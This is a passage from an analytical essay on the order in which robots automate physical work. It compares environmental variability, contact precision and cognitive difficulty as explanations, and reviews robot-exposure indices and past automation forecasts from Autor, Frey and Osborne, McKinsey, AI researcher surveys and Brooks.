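Robotaxis and underwater survey vehicles are the main counterexamples to the variability claim. Both work in environments at the most varied level of the three-level scale, yet both reached routine use before any robot could cable a desktop computer. Cognitive difficulty doesn't explain this either, since plugging in cables takes less judgement than driving across a city.

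The first difference is room for error. A US traffic lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 2 metres, which leaves more than 80 cm on each side. A seabed survey vehicle can drift a metre off course and still produce a usable picture if its images overlap. A plug has to line up with its socket to within about a millimetre, and often at the right angle.

When a robot touches something, a small position error produces a force roughly equal to the error multiplied by the stiffness of whatever it is pushing on. If a plug and its mounting have a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, a robot that moves 1 mm too far presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, and may bend a pin. This matters less for a car, which touches only the road, through soft tyres, or for an underwater vehicle, which touches only water.

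Rivière and Denain add that simulation carries over to reality more reliably for navigation than for handling objects. A simulator can render a street and calculate a car's path fairly accurately, but friction, bending cables and slipping grippers are much harder to model. Developers can therefore train navigation robots cheaply on simulated rare situations, so variation hinders these robots less.

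The environment can also be fairly forgiving for these vehicles. The open sea has currents and poor visibility but very few things to hit. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, steering itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. It flew over unprepared ground, but nothing moved into its path.

Contact is only a partial explanation, since milking robots have handled live animals since 1992, and it may be a temporary one. Physical Intelligence's robot turned keys without sensing force, and the creator of that challenge told Scientific American that more recorded demonstrations had apparently been enough. If so, fine assembly lags partly because of a shortage of data, which companies can pay to fix.

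Money could also explain some of the order. Taxi rides and freight are enormous markets, and one driving system can serve all of them, while a pepper harvester serves one crop for part of the year. Investors would probably have backed self-driving cars first even if driving and picking had been equally hard for robots. Comparing tasks that use the same kind of movement partly removes this problem. Among driving tasks, automation reached closed mine roads before public streets, as variability predicts, but it also reached city streets before freeways, which variability does not predict.

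## What occupational exposure indices measure and predict

The record of surgical, warehouse and field robots covers a few dozen tasks, and somebody had tried to build a robot for nearly every one of them. Exposure indices score almost every occupation in the United States, but they are a poor test of whether low variability goes with early automation across the economy. Most score the abilities a job requires and leave out where the worker uses them. An index that Anthropic published in September 2026 includes the setting, but only by making it part of the definition of exposure.

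### From robot capabilities to a score

Sartor and colleagues published the Robotics Occupational Exposure (ROE) index in October 2026. It starts from a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing force, and O*NET's list of 52 human abilities, which range from manual dexterity to written expression. A language model drew the robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents.

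A second, smaller language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times in each of four roles: robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and workplace safety inspector. *X* is a pair's average rating divided by four, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The prompt told the model to assume that the robot already had the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability, regulation and what present-day robots can do. A high *X* therefore means only that using the capability involves the ability.

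Each ability's total, *R*, is the sum of its *X* values over the 16 capabilities. Manual dexterity has an *R* of 7.00, with 1.00 from each of the four capabilities for handling objects, 0.97 from physical collaboration with people, and about 2 from the other eleven together. Spatial orientation, or knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings, has the highest total (11.75), and written expression has the lowest (0.31).

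O*NET rates how important each ability is to an occupation, from 1 to 5, and what level of it the occupation needs, from 0 to 7. The index turns these ratings into a weight, *w*, and takes a weighted average of *R*:

*w* = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

raw ROE = sum of (*R* × *w*) ÷ sum of *w*

The last step subtracts the average score across all occupations and divides by the standard deviation, so an average occupation scores 0 and one that is a standard deviation above average scores 1.

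### Two jobs with the same abilities

In an invented example, one worker sorts returned toys at a fixed bench, where a belt delivers them one at a time, and another picks toys up from the floors of strangers' bedrooms. To keep the arithmetic short, the example includes only three O*NET abilities, and both jobs have the same ratings.

| Ability | *R* | Importance | Level | *w* | *R* × *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
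| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.40 | 2.80 |
| Depth perception | 8.35 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| Oral comprehension | 2.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Total | | | | 0.84 | 5.22 |

Every term in the formula is the same for both jobs, so both have a raw score of 5.22 ÷ 0.84, or 6.21. They score the same even though warehouse robots already do work close to the bench job, while robots for the bedroom job are still in the lab.

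Real ratings would probably differ a little, and the difference could make matters worse. Someone who works in a new home every day has to keep track of where things are, so O*NET's raters might list spatial orientation for that job. If they gave it an importance of 3 and a level of 2.8, the bedroom job's raw score would rise to 7.44, and more varied surroundings would make the job look more exposed to robots. That is reasonable for identifying jobs where a robot that could find its way around would be useful, but backwards for predicting which job robots will take over first.

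Cognitive difficulty affects the score. Suppose the bench worker also has to read a lot of safety documents, so that written comprehension (*R* = 1.06) gets an importance of 4 and a level of 4.2. The raw score falls from 6.21 to 4.34, although the toys and the handling haven't changed. Abilities that involve thought mostly have a low *R*, so adding them lowers the average. An index built this way therefore assumes something close to the cognitive-difficulty predictor and omits environmental variability.

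A few cognitive abilities, including spatial orientation, are exceptions and score highly, but the tendency is strong enough to explain most of the results.

### Construction, farming and the education gradient

Across 774 occupations, ROE ranges from −2.38 to 2.11. Pile-driver operators rank first, followed by sewing machine operators, hand sewers and logging equipment operators. Tree trimmers and commercial fishers are also in the top 20. University teaching occupations make up most of the bottom 20.

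The table gives average scores for nine of the 22 job families, next to averages from an older index of exposure to language models. The averages use the 682 occupations that appear in both indices.

| Job family | Robot exposure (ROE) | Language model exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
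| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | 1.02 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (exactly reversed). The rank correlation between robot and language model exposure across all 22 families is −0.93. ROE has a rank correlation of −0.71 with the education an occupation requires and −0.42 with wages.

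The figure for education is mostly a consequence of ROE's formula, so it is weak evidence that robots take over the least intellectually demanding work first. Sartor and colleagues also built a cruder index that scores O*NET's 19 physical and movement abilities as 1 and everything else as 0. Its rank correlation with ROE is 0.93, so ROE is approximately a measure of how physical a job is, and physical jobs tend to require less schooling. The two indices disagree on occupations such as air traffic controllers, who score higher on ROE because they depend on spatial orientation and depth perception, and dancers, who score lower because ROE gives little weight to strength and stamina.

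The −0.93 has a similar origin, since both indices weight the same O*NET abilities and the language model index gives more weight to those that ROE gives less. Neither index measures how hard anything is for a machine, so the number does not confirm Moravec's paradox.

ROE scores vary little within manual work, where environmental variability is supposed to matter. Construction and production are only 0.14 standard deviations apart, although factories have used robots for more than half a century and most construction robots are still in pilots. When the researchers extended the scores to 250 industries, logging ranked first and warehousing and storage ranked twentieth, roughly the reverse of current robot use.

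Sartor and colleagues offer the index as an upper bound, not a forecast, and advise treating it as a ranking rather than a set of levels. When seven people rated 50 of the pairs, their ranking was close to the language model's (a rank correlation of 0.81), but they rated 82% of the pairs higher than the model did.

The index is no better at testing the contact explanation. The researchers removed each capability in turn and recalculated the ranking. Removing touch and force sensing changed it least, moving the average occupation by 0.4 percentile points. The change was small because the formula adds capabilities together, so removing touch takes less than 6% off manual dexterity's total. This result seems to conflict with the warehouse arms that smashed through soft barriers because they couldn't feel them. In a real task, a robot that can't feel a plug going in may fail every time, however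 good its cameras are. The researchers acknowledge that their index can't represent a task that needs several capabilities at once.

### Anthropic's four levels

Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, who built Anthropic's index, rated tasks instead of abilities and asked what robots can do now. They covered about 19,000 O*NET tasks in roughly 900 occupations, and sorted the physical ones by the most demanding setting in which a robot could do them:

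- E0: robots can't do the task, even in a space designed for them.
- E1: robots can do it only in a space designed for them, such as an assembly line.
- E2: robots can also do it in an orderly place where people work, such as a warehouse.
- E3: robots can also do it where conditions change unpredictably, such as a street.

An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

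According to 최's summary, physical tasks make up 46% of US working time, and robots can do 74% of that in at least one of the three settings. This equals 34% of all working hours, which Anthropic gives as its main result. The second column below shows the breakdown by level from press summaries of the study. These figures are rounded, but they add up to the published 34% and 46%. The other two columns are calculated from them by division.

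| Level | Share of all working time | Share of physical work | Share of physical work at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3, unpredictable settings | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| E2, orderly workplaces | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| E1, robot-built settings only | 23% | 50% | 74% |
| E0, not at all | 12% | 26% | |

Robots can do about 74% of physical work in settings arranged for them, 24% in orderly workplaces, and 2% where conditions are unpredictable. Each step towards a less controlled setting cuts the share by at least two-thirds. This appears to be the strongest support in any index for the claim that environmental variability predicts which physical jobs are automated first.

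Some of that decline is true by definition. A robot that can do a task on a street can presumably do it in a warehouse too, so the cumulative share could only fall or stay level as the settings became harder. But it could have fallen by much less, for example from 74% to 70% to 65%, which would have meant that the setting made little difference to what robots could do. The actual decline shows that the setting still matters a great deal for the robots of 2026.

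These ratings don't show that variability predicts the order in which robots take over tasks. The same rater judged both whether a robot could do a task and how orderly the place had to be, so variability and automation aren't separate measurements that a forecaster could compare. The scale also describes the setting a robot can cope with, not the setting where the work is done. Packing boxes and clearing a stranger's kitchen table might both be rated E1, although only the packing is already done in a place that somebody could fence off.

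A proper test would need a separate rating of how much each task's surroundings vary when a person does it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's physical scale comes closest, and they estimate that unstructured handling takes up about a fifth of US labour time. Compared with the 1% at E3, this suggests robots can do only a small part of such work where it now happens. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different raters and drew their boundaries differently, and much of the 1% is probably driving.

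The E1 row matters more for the rival explanation about rebuilding workplaces. Half of all physical work is in this category, which covers work a robot can do only if someone has first arranged the surroundings. For that half, knowing what robots can do does little to predict automation, which depends on whether redesigning the workplace is worth the cost.

### How much to trust the ratings

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to analyse the jobs and estimate working time, robot capabilities and costs, as the translator and technology writer 中村航 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*. No one measured the robots' capabilities in workplaces, and for some tasks Claude inferred them from examples of similar work.

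That last step may be unreliable here because similar tasks often differ in how variable they are. A robot that folds uniform towels, for example, is very weak evidence that a robot could fold a family's washing. If Claude treated such tasks as closely comparable, it will have rated some tasks too high, at E1 instead of E0 or E2 instead of E1, and these errors would be most common in varied work. The true decline from one setting to the next would then be steeper than the table shows.

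Claude may also have made the opposite error, putting a task at E1 simply because all the robots it had information about worked in factories. If nobody had tried a robot elsewhere, one might still have worked there. Both problems would shrink if the raters also recorded, for each task, whether the evidence was a deployment, a demonstration or an analogy.

### Repair and nursing

The most informative disagreement between the indices is about repair work. Installation and repair has an average ROE of 0.92, fifth highest of the 22 families and only slightly below production. But Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs with low exposure, because robots can do little of it "even in highly controlled environments".

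Both indices are accurate for what they measure. A repairer's ability-based score is high because the job depends on manual dexterity, steady hands and depth perception, all of which relate closely to what robots do. But nobody has demonstrated a robot that can do most of the job.

The qualification about controlled environments means that a clean, well-lit, fenced workshop wouldn't be enough to automate repair. This doesn't count against the variability claim, because a controlled environment removes only variation in the surroundings. Each machine on the bench is still a different model from the last, with a different fault and a different stripped screw. Anthropic's scale holds the place constant and lets the object vary, and in repair nearly all of the variation is in the object.

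Repair also involves diagnosis, cramped spaces and parts that have to fit exactly. E0 therefore mixes tasks that robots can't do because the objects vary, because the contact is too precise, or because the worker has to work out what is wrong. A forecaster can't tell from the 12% of working time at that level which of these matters most. One way to find out would be to test whether robots could do a single repair, such as replacing the same pump in the same model of boiler. If they could, the obstacle would be variation among the objects; otherwise, it would be contact.

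The two indices disagree less sharply about nursing. The healthcare practitioner family scores 0.06 on ROE, almost exactly the average for all occupations, while Anthropic places nursing among the least exposed jobs. The family also includes dentists, surgeons and pharmacists, so its average is weak evidence about nurses in particular. Sartor and colleagues compared the two indices and found that dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on ROE and near zero on Anthropic's index. Bank tellers show the reverse pattern, possibly because machines already handle cash.

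Cognitive difficulty and environmental variability would give different forecasts for nursing and general repair. Nurses train for years, while general repairers often learn on the job, so cognitive difficulty suggests that robots will automate repair sooner. Both jobs would score similarly high on environmental variability, because each patient and each broken machine is different. Neither forecast can be tested while robots do very little of either job.

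### Robot patents and technology readiness

The economist Michael Webb built an earlier measure of robot exposure from patents in 2019. He compared the text of robot patents with O*NET's task descriptions, so an occupation scores high if inventors have patented machines for the tasks its workers do. Because the patents are old, they mostly describe programmed machines for repetitive work in structured places, above all factories. Low variability therefore enters his index indirectly, through the kinds of robots inventors had built.

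An index of past factory robots and an index of abilities that future robots could use rank occupations similarly. Across 332 occupations, Sartor and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.79 between ROE and Webb's scores, 0.77 between ROE and Anthropic's index, and 0.70 between Webb's and Anthropic's.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. If two indices agreed perfectly on which half of all occupations is manual and which half is desk work, but ranked the occupations within each half in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.75. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12. The two halves have average ranks of 1/4 and 3/4, so the variance between them is 1/16, which is three-quarters of the total.

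The correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 between the three indices are about what would be expected if they agreed only in separating manual jobs like lorry driving from office jobs like accounting. The real indices probably also agree to some extent within manual work, and the economy doesn't divide neatly into two kinds of job. But the variability claim is about which manual jobs are automated first, for example whether robots take over lorry driving before plumbing, so the informative statistic would be the correlation among manual occupations alone.

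In 2022 the roboticist Antonio Paolillo and colleagues tried to account for the maturity of the technology, which ROE leaves out. In *How to compete with robots by assessing job automation risks and resilient alternatives*, they matched robot abilities to the human abilities listed in O*NET. They then estimated each robot ability's technology readiness level, a nine-step engineering scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in use. From this they calculated an automation risk index for 967 occupations. Physicists had the lowest risk, and slaughterers and meat packers had the highest.

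Readiness is an improvement because it separates mature abilities from those that exist only in the lab, but maturity depends on the setting. Robots have gripped known parts in welding cells for decades, yet they still fumble unknown objects on a bedroom floor, and a single readiness level for "gripping" has to cover both. The top of the ranking shows the problem. Carcasses vary slightly in shape and cutting them is a contact task, so the variability claim and the contact explanation would both predict that meat cutting is automated well after packing boxed goods.

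The best-known index is older than all of these. In it, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated each occupation's probability of computerisation, and their predictions were specific enough to check.

### What robots cost

Anthropic's index is the only one of these with a cost estimate. According to 中村, the researchers added up purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, and compared the yearly total for a robot system with the cost of people doing the same amount of work. Robots can do, in some setting, work that takes up 34% of all working time, but they were cheaper than people for only 0.3%.

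The gap is so wide partly because a robot that does one task, such as welding, leaves the surrounding tasks to people. Those tasks also tend to be more varied, since welding the joint is the most regular part of a welder's day.

According to 최, the researchers' estimate that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% assumes that robot prices fall by about 3% a year, in line with the past. After 40 years, prices would be about 30% of today's level (0.97^40), so the forecast implies that robots would have to become some 70% cheaper before they could compete on cost for a tenth of the work. A 20% fall from today's level would take about seven years at that rate and raise the share only to 0.8%.

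中村 notes that these numbers also assume fixed wages and job content, although the study includes scenarios with faster progress. Both assumptions probably make the wait look longer, the first if wages keep rising faster than robot prices and the second if Hanson is right about neighbouring tasks. Using a national average creates an error in the other direction, because it doesn't show how few sites have enough work to pay for a redesign.

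Cost seems to favour automating regular work. The example of a cost-competitive occupation in 최's summary is packing, where robots can do 97% of the tasks. Packing is low in variability, low in cognitive difficulty and concentrated in large warehouses, so it fits nearly every explanation and can't help to choose between them.

### Fifty years of wages and employment

Researchers can also test an index by checking whether it predicts what happened to workers. Anthropic found that wages and employment fell more in exposed jobs over 50 years, and Webb had reported something similar for his patent measure between 1980 and 2010. In a review of automation forecasts, Epoch AI concludes that changes in hiring and wages across the economy have partly validated several such methods, for both software and robots.

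That supports exposure indices, but only to a limited extent. Trade and changes in demand hit factory jobs over the same decades, so an index that only marked whether a job was in a factory would have passed the same test. An index based on what robots can do in 2026 also benefits from hindsight, since robots can do some of those tasks because employers began automating them decades ago.

The result also concerns occupations, while the variability claim concerns tasks. If robots took over a third of a job and employers then needed fewer people, the data would show a decline for the whole occupation, whether that third was the most regular part of the job or the least.

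Exposure has grown slowly. Anthropic estimates that the share of physical work robots can't do has shrunk by about 2% a year. That share is now 26%, so the decline is about half a percentage point a year. If it keeps shrinking by 2% a year, robots will still be unable to do about 21% of physical work in ten years, and halving the current share will take 34 years. Progress may well be faster than this, given how quickly robot benchmark scores rose in the autumn of 2026.

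This way of counting also misses the progress that matters most for varied work. A task leaves the "can't do" group when a robot first manages it in a purpose-built cell. If the robot later learns to do it in a warehouse and then in a stranger's house, the task moves from E1 to E2 to E3, but the total stays at 74%. To find out whether robots were overcoming variation, researchers would have to repeat the ratings every year and track how the 24% and the 2% change.

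## Past forecasts of physical automation and their errors

The people who built the recent exposure indices could see what robots already did. Old forecasts avoid that problem because forecasters made them before the outcomes were known. A forecast can be too early or too late, or it can put tasks in the wrong order. The error can be about feasibility, if machines couldn't do the work, or about adoption, if they could but employers didn't buy them.

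In the 1960s, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, which was far too early. He was more accurate about the order of automation, which he based on environmental variability. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that requires flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Sixty years later, people still operate most excavators, even in mines with self-driving trucks.

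### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) distinguished routine from non-routine tasks, and many later forecasts by economists start from this distinction. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. They split each kind into manual work and information work, and predicted how computers would affect each of the four classes.

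| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace many workers | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: little effect |
| Information | Record-keeping, calculation: machines replace many workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing: computers make workers more productive |

Routineness is distinct from both environmental variability and cognitive difficulty, though it overlaps with variability. A varied task is hard to program because it needs a rule for every case that can come up. Cognitive difficulty has almost no bearing on whether a task is routine, since long calculations are hard for people but perfectly routine. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues cited Simon's point about controlling the environment.

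The classes correctly put repetitive assembly before cleaning but did worse on picking and truck driving. Haul trucks have driven themselves around mines since 2008, while robots that pick goods from Amazon's shelves are still in pilots. The items are jumbled differently for each pick, although picking looks routine because the instruction is simple: take this item from that bin.

The evidence was also weaker for manual work than for desk work. Autor and colleagues measured the tasks in American jobs as percentiles of the 1960 distribution. Between 1980 and 1998, the average for routine information tasks fell from 51.8 to 44.4, while the average for non-routine analytical tasks rose from 53.2 to 58.7. Both kinds of manual task declined by fairly similar amounts, routine from 53.8 to 49.2 and non-routine from 44.4 to 41.3.

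### Driving in traffic

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane listed steering a car through city traffic as non-routine, but wrote only that nobody could "at present" describe the skill as a set of rules. Levy and Murnane went further in their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*. They described a truck driver taking in a constant stream of sights, sounds and touch, and found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce a left turn against oncoming traffic.

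In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles. In 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course. Neither course had city traffic, but by 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads, and in 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public.

Levy and Murnane were right that driving is difficult, and probably also right that nobody would ever write down the rules for a left turn. After their book came out, it took 16 years and billions of dollars to launch the first public driverless service, and remote staff still help Waymo's cars.

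Forecasters who doubted that computers could drive mistook the limits of hand-written rules for the limits of machines. Engineers instead trained models on driving data, and gave the cars laser scanners and detailed maps so the software didn't have to work out the road from scratch. The economist Daniel Susskind uses driving as an example of how forecasts based on task classes have often underestimated new technology. He argues that machines can do a task in a way that makes the distinction between routine and non-routine work irrelevant.

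The claim that variability delays automation is open to the same mistake. Robots that follow a script fail when conditions vary, and in 2004 nearly every working robot followed one. A forecaster needs a reason to think that new methods will also struggle with variation before concluding that varied work will be automated late, and a much stronger reason before concluding that it never will be.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

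The most quoted forecast of the following decade is the estimate by Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within "a decade or two". They reached it in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. The question was whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They said yes for 37.
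2. They chose nine O*NET ratings to represent three bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the nine ratings. It gives each occupation a score, *f*, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*f*), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%.
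4. They applied the classifier to 702 occupations and added up the employment in those with a probability above 0.7.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) tested its classifier by repeatedly training it on half of the labelled occupations and scoring the rest. When one occupation was labelled "automatable" and another wasn't, the classifier gave the first a higher score about 89% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, not with anything that robots later did.

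Variability is prominent in Frey and Osborne's reasoning. They wrote that homes are hard for robots because homes are cluttered with irregular objects, whereas supermarkets, warehouses and hospitals were designed for wheeled objects. They also expected builders to move work into factories, where robots face less variation. Yet only one of the nine O*NET ratings they used, cramped workspaces, was meant to capture unstructured work. Like O*NET's other working-condition items, it measures how much workers are exposed to a condition rather than how much the condition varies.

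Frey and Osborne expected cramped workspaces and a need for manual dexterity to protect jobs from automation, but their model tended to give jobs with these features higher probabilities of automation. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) compared the predicted probabilities with the rating for each feature. A rise in probability from 0 to 1 was associated with a rating 0.42 points higher for cramped workspaces and 1.07 points higher for manual dexterity. Coelli and Borland think this is probably because jobs that need dexterity rarely need much creativity or persuasion, and the ratings for those skills strongly affected the predictions. The estimate that 47% of jobs are at high risk is therefore closer to a forecast based on cognitive difficulty than one based on variability, even though Frey and Osborne argued partly from variability.

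The researchers labeled dishwashers, fast-food cooks, sewing machine operators and taxi drivers as fully automatable with equipment available in 2013. None of these jobs were, and only taxi driving has since come close. Their "no" labels for manual jobs, which included plumbers, housekeeping cleaners and hairdressers, have held up better. Most of those jobs have more varied surroundings than a restaurant kitchen, so the hand labels seem to contain some information about variability that is missing from the nine ratings.

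"The Future of Employment" (2013) put a substantial share of construction employment at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne admitted that this was surprising at first sight and explained it by prefabrication, which moves work into factories where conditions vary less. Construction robots are still mostly in pilots, but the forecast allowed "a decade or two," which runs until 2033.

The headline number also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Coelli and Borland found that counting occupations with a probability of automation above 0.5 gives 64% of jobs, while counting only those above 0.9 gives 31%. Melanie Arntz and her colleagues applied the probabilities to individual workers' reported tasks and got 9%. Their estimate isn't clearly better, because their data distinguished only 39 broad groups of occupations, which hides much of the difference between jobs.

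### Employment after the forecasts

Coelli and Borland also checked the probabilities against US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the rest. After they controlled for whether a job was routine and whether it was manual, they found no detectable relation between the probabilities and employment growth. They concluded that economists should keep using the older routine-based classes.

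That advice is less useful for physical work. The routine classes did well in the test because routine desk jobs grew by only about 1%. Routine manual jobs grew by about 11% and non-routine manual jobs by about 12%, a difference well within the statistical error. So neither method predicted which manual jobs would grow more slowly.

In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel reviewed 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples, including some physical jobs. The bureau's own ten-year projections gave him a second benchmark.

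| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Labourers who move freight and stock | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Farmworkers and equipment operators | −2.4% | +9.3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Janitors | +4.4% | +1.2% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | +5.7% | −0.3% |
| Welders | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Surgeons (except eye surgeons) | +17.0% | −30.0% |
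| All occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Employment in jobs that move freight by hand grew by more than a quarter in the decade when Amazon bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva, probably because online shopping added more work than robots saved. The number of surgeons fell by nearly a third, which Handel thinks probably had nothing to do with robots. These employment figures therefore can't show which tasks machines took over first.

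The table also doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's 47%, because they estimated how many jobs machines could do and wrote that they weren't predicting how many jobs would actually be automated. Handel points out that losing nearly half of all jobs in 20 years would require a typical occupation to shrink by about 25% a decade, and that only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018.

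Slow adoption explains some of the gap between forecasts and outcomes. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up showed a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year, and some writers expected fast-food employment to fall by a quarter to a half by about 2030. If the start-up's figures were right, the machine was feasible and something else held it back.

Robot prices may also explain some of the errors. Frey and Osborne cited a fall of about 10% a year, which they expected to speed up. At 10% a year, a robot in 2026 would cost a quarter of its 2013 price. At the 3% a year that Anthropic uses for its projections, it would still cost two-thirds. If prices fell at the slower rate, a forecaster who assumed the faster one would have predicted adoption too early, even if they were right about what robots could do.

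Forecasts that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear were wrong about what was technically feasible. In 2018, no company could run freight without a driver on public roads at any price. Fear of these job losses was one reason the roboticist Rodney Brooks began publishing dated predictions that year, as he recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022).

### McKinsey's predictable and unpredictable work

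McKinsey's consultants made the clearest early forecast based on variability. They divided US work into more than 2,000 activities and estimated how much of the time spent on each kind of activity already demonstrated technology could save. *These Are the Jobs Least Likely to Go to Robots* (Manyika, Chui and Miremadi, 2016) summarises the results, and the firm's own publications give them in full.

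| Kind of work | Share of US working time | Share automatable with 2016 technology |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 78% |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 25% |
| Dealing with customers and suppliers | 16% | 20% |
| Applying expertise | 14% | 18% |
| Managing people | 7% | 9% |

Multiplying the columns and adding the results gives McKinsey's estimate that 45% of paid activities could be automated. Predictable and unpredictable physical work differ in how easily someone can anticipate changes, though they may take equal thought. McKinsey's example of an unpredictable task was making hotel beds, because guests throw their pillows in different places and leave clothes on the covers.

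The predicted order, in which physical work in predictable settings is automated before work in unpredictable ones, has held up for ten years. Machines routinely assemble and pack goods, while hotel staff still make the beds. Manyika and colleagues suggested that this "might change soon" because of the amount of research on unpredictable settings. That was too early, though a robot has now made beds in homes it had never seen. The forecast also partly described conditions at the time, because the consultants rated technology that already existed, and the robots of 2016 worked almost entirely in predictable places.

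McKinsey's largest errors concerned desk work. It listed coding software and writing promotional materials among the activities that need expertise, a category it rated as harder to automate than making hotel beds. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. McKinsey ordered tasks correctly where it relied on variability, but made mistakes where it assumed that needing experience and judgement would make a task hard to automate.

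McKinsey's January 2017 report raised its physical figures only slightly, from 78% to 81% for predictable settings and from 25% to 26% for unpredictable ones. In November 2025 it estimated that robots could do work that takes up 13% of US working hours, and software agents 44%. The 2016 table implies about 17% for physical work (18% × 78% + 12% × 25%). The definitions changed, so the fall from 17% to 13% may mean little, but nine years of progress in robotics didn't lead McKinsey to raise its estimate.

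### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach a list of milestones. The table lists three physical milestones and three that involve only thinking and writing, with the year by which the typical forecast gave each a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not reached |
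| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | A few routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | Not reached |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Reached, at least in part |

The researchers' forecast for laundry was at least four years too early, and their forecast for the contest was about 25 years too late. Even the best clothes-folding robots are still much slower than people.

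Three milestones have been reached and three haven't, which gives twelve pairs with a known order. The survey ordered six of them correctly, as many as guessing would be expected to. Of the nine pairs that compare a physical milestone with a mental one, it got three right. Six milestones chosen from a list of 32 tasks and a few occupations prove little, but all six errors put a physical milestone before a mental one. The forecast dates run roughly in order of how long people train, from folding clothes to research mathematics. The researchers seem to have relied on cognitive difficulty without saying so, and Moravec's paradox would have predicted the order better.

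The survey is much less informative about physical work, because none of its three physical milestones has been reached and the order the researchers predicted can't yet be checked. Truck driving looks closest, but they expected laundry first.

Grace's team repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Between the two, the typical forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 forecast for every occupation, instead of every task, was 2116. A machine that can do all tasks can presumably do all jobs, so the 69-year gap suggests that researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording. This is a reason not to rely on their date for surgeons or read much into small changes in it.

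### Household robots and Brooks's scorecard

In Scientific American in 2007, Bill Gates compared robotics to the computer industry of the 1970s and reported that South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. South Korea missed this goal, which was an industrial target and was not based on environmental variability or cognitive difficulty.

Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale early, in 2002, and a company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Homes are among the most varied workplaces, so a ranking by variability would have put vacuuming near the end. But a robot vacuum doesn't have to grip anything, can bump into a chair without harm and can leave a missed corner for the next day. It also does only part of a housekeeper's job, and Handel found that the number of maids and housekeepers hardly changed during 16 years of robot vacuum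 sales.

Brooks publicly scores his own predictions each year and plans to continue until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about physical work, with their status from Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, updated for Waymo's growth since then.

| Prediction made in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026 |
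| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far off |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote help |
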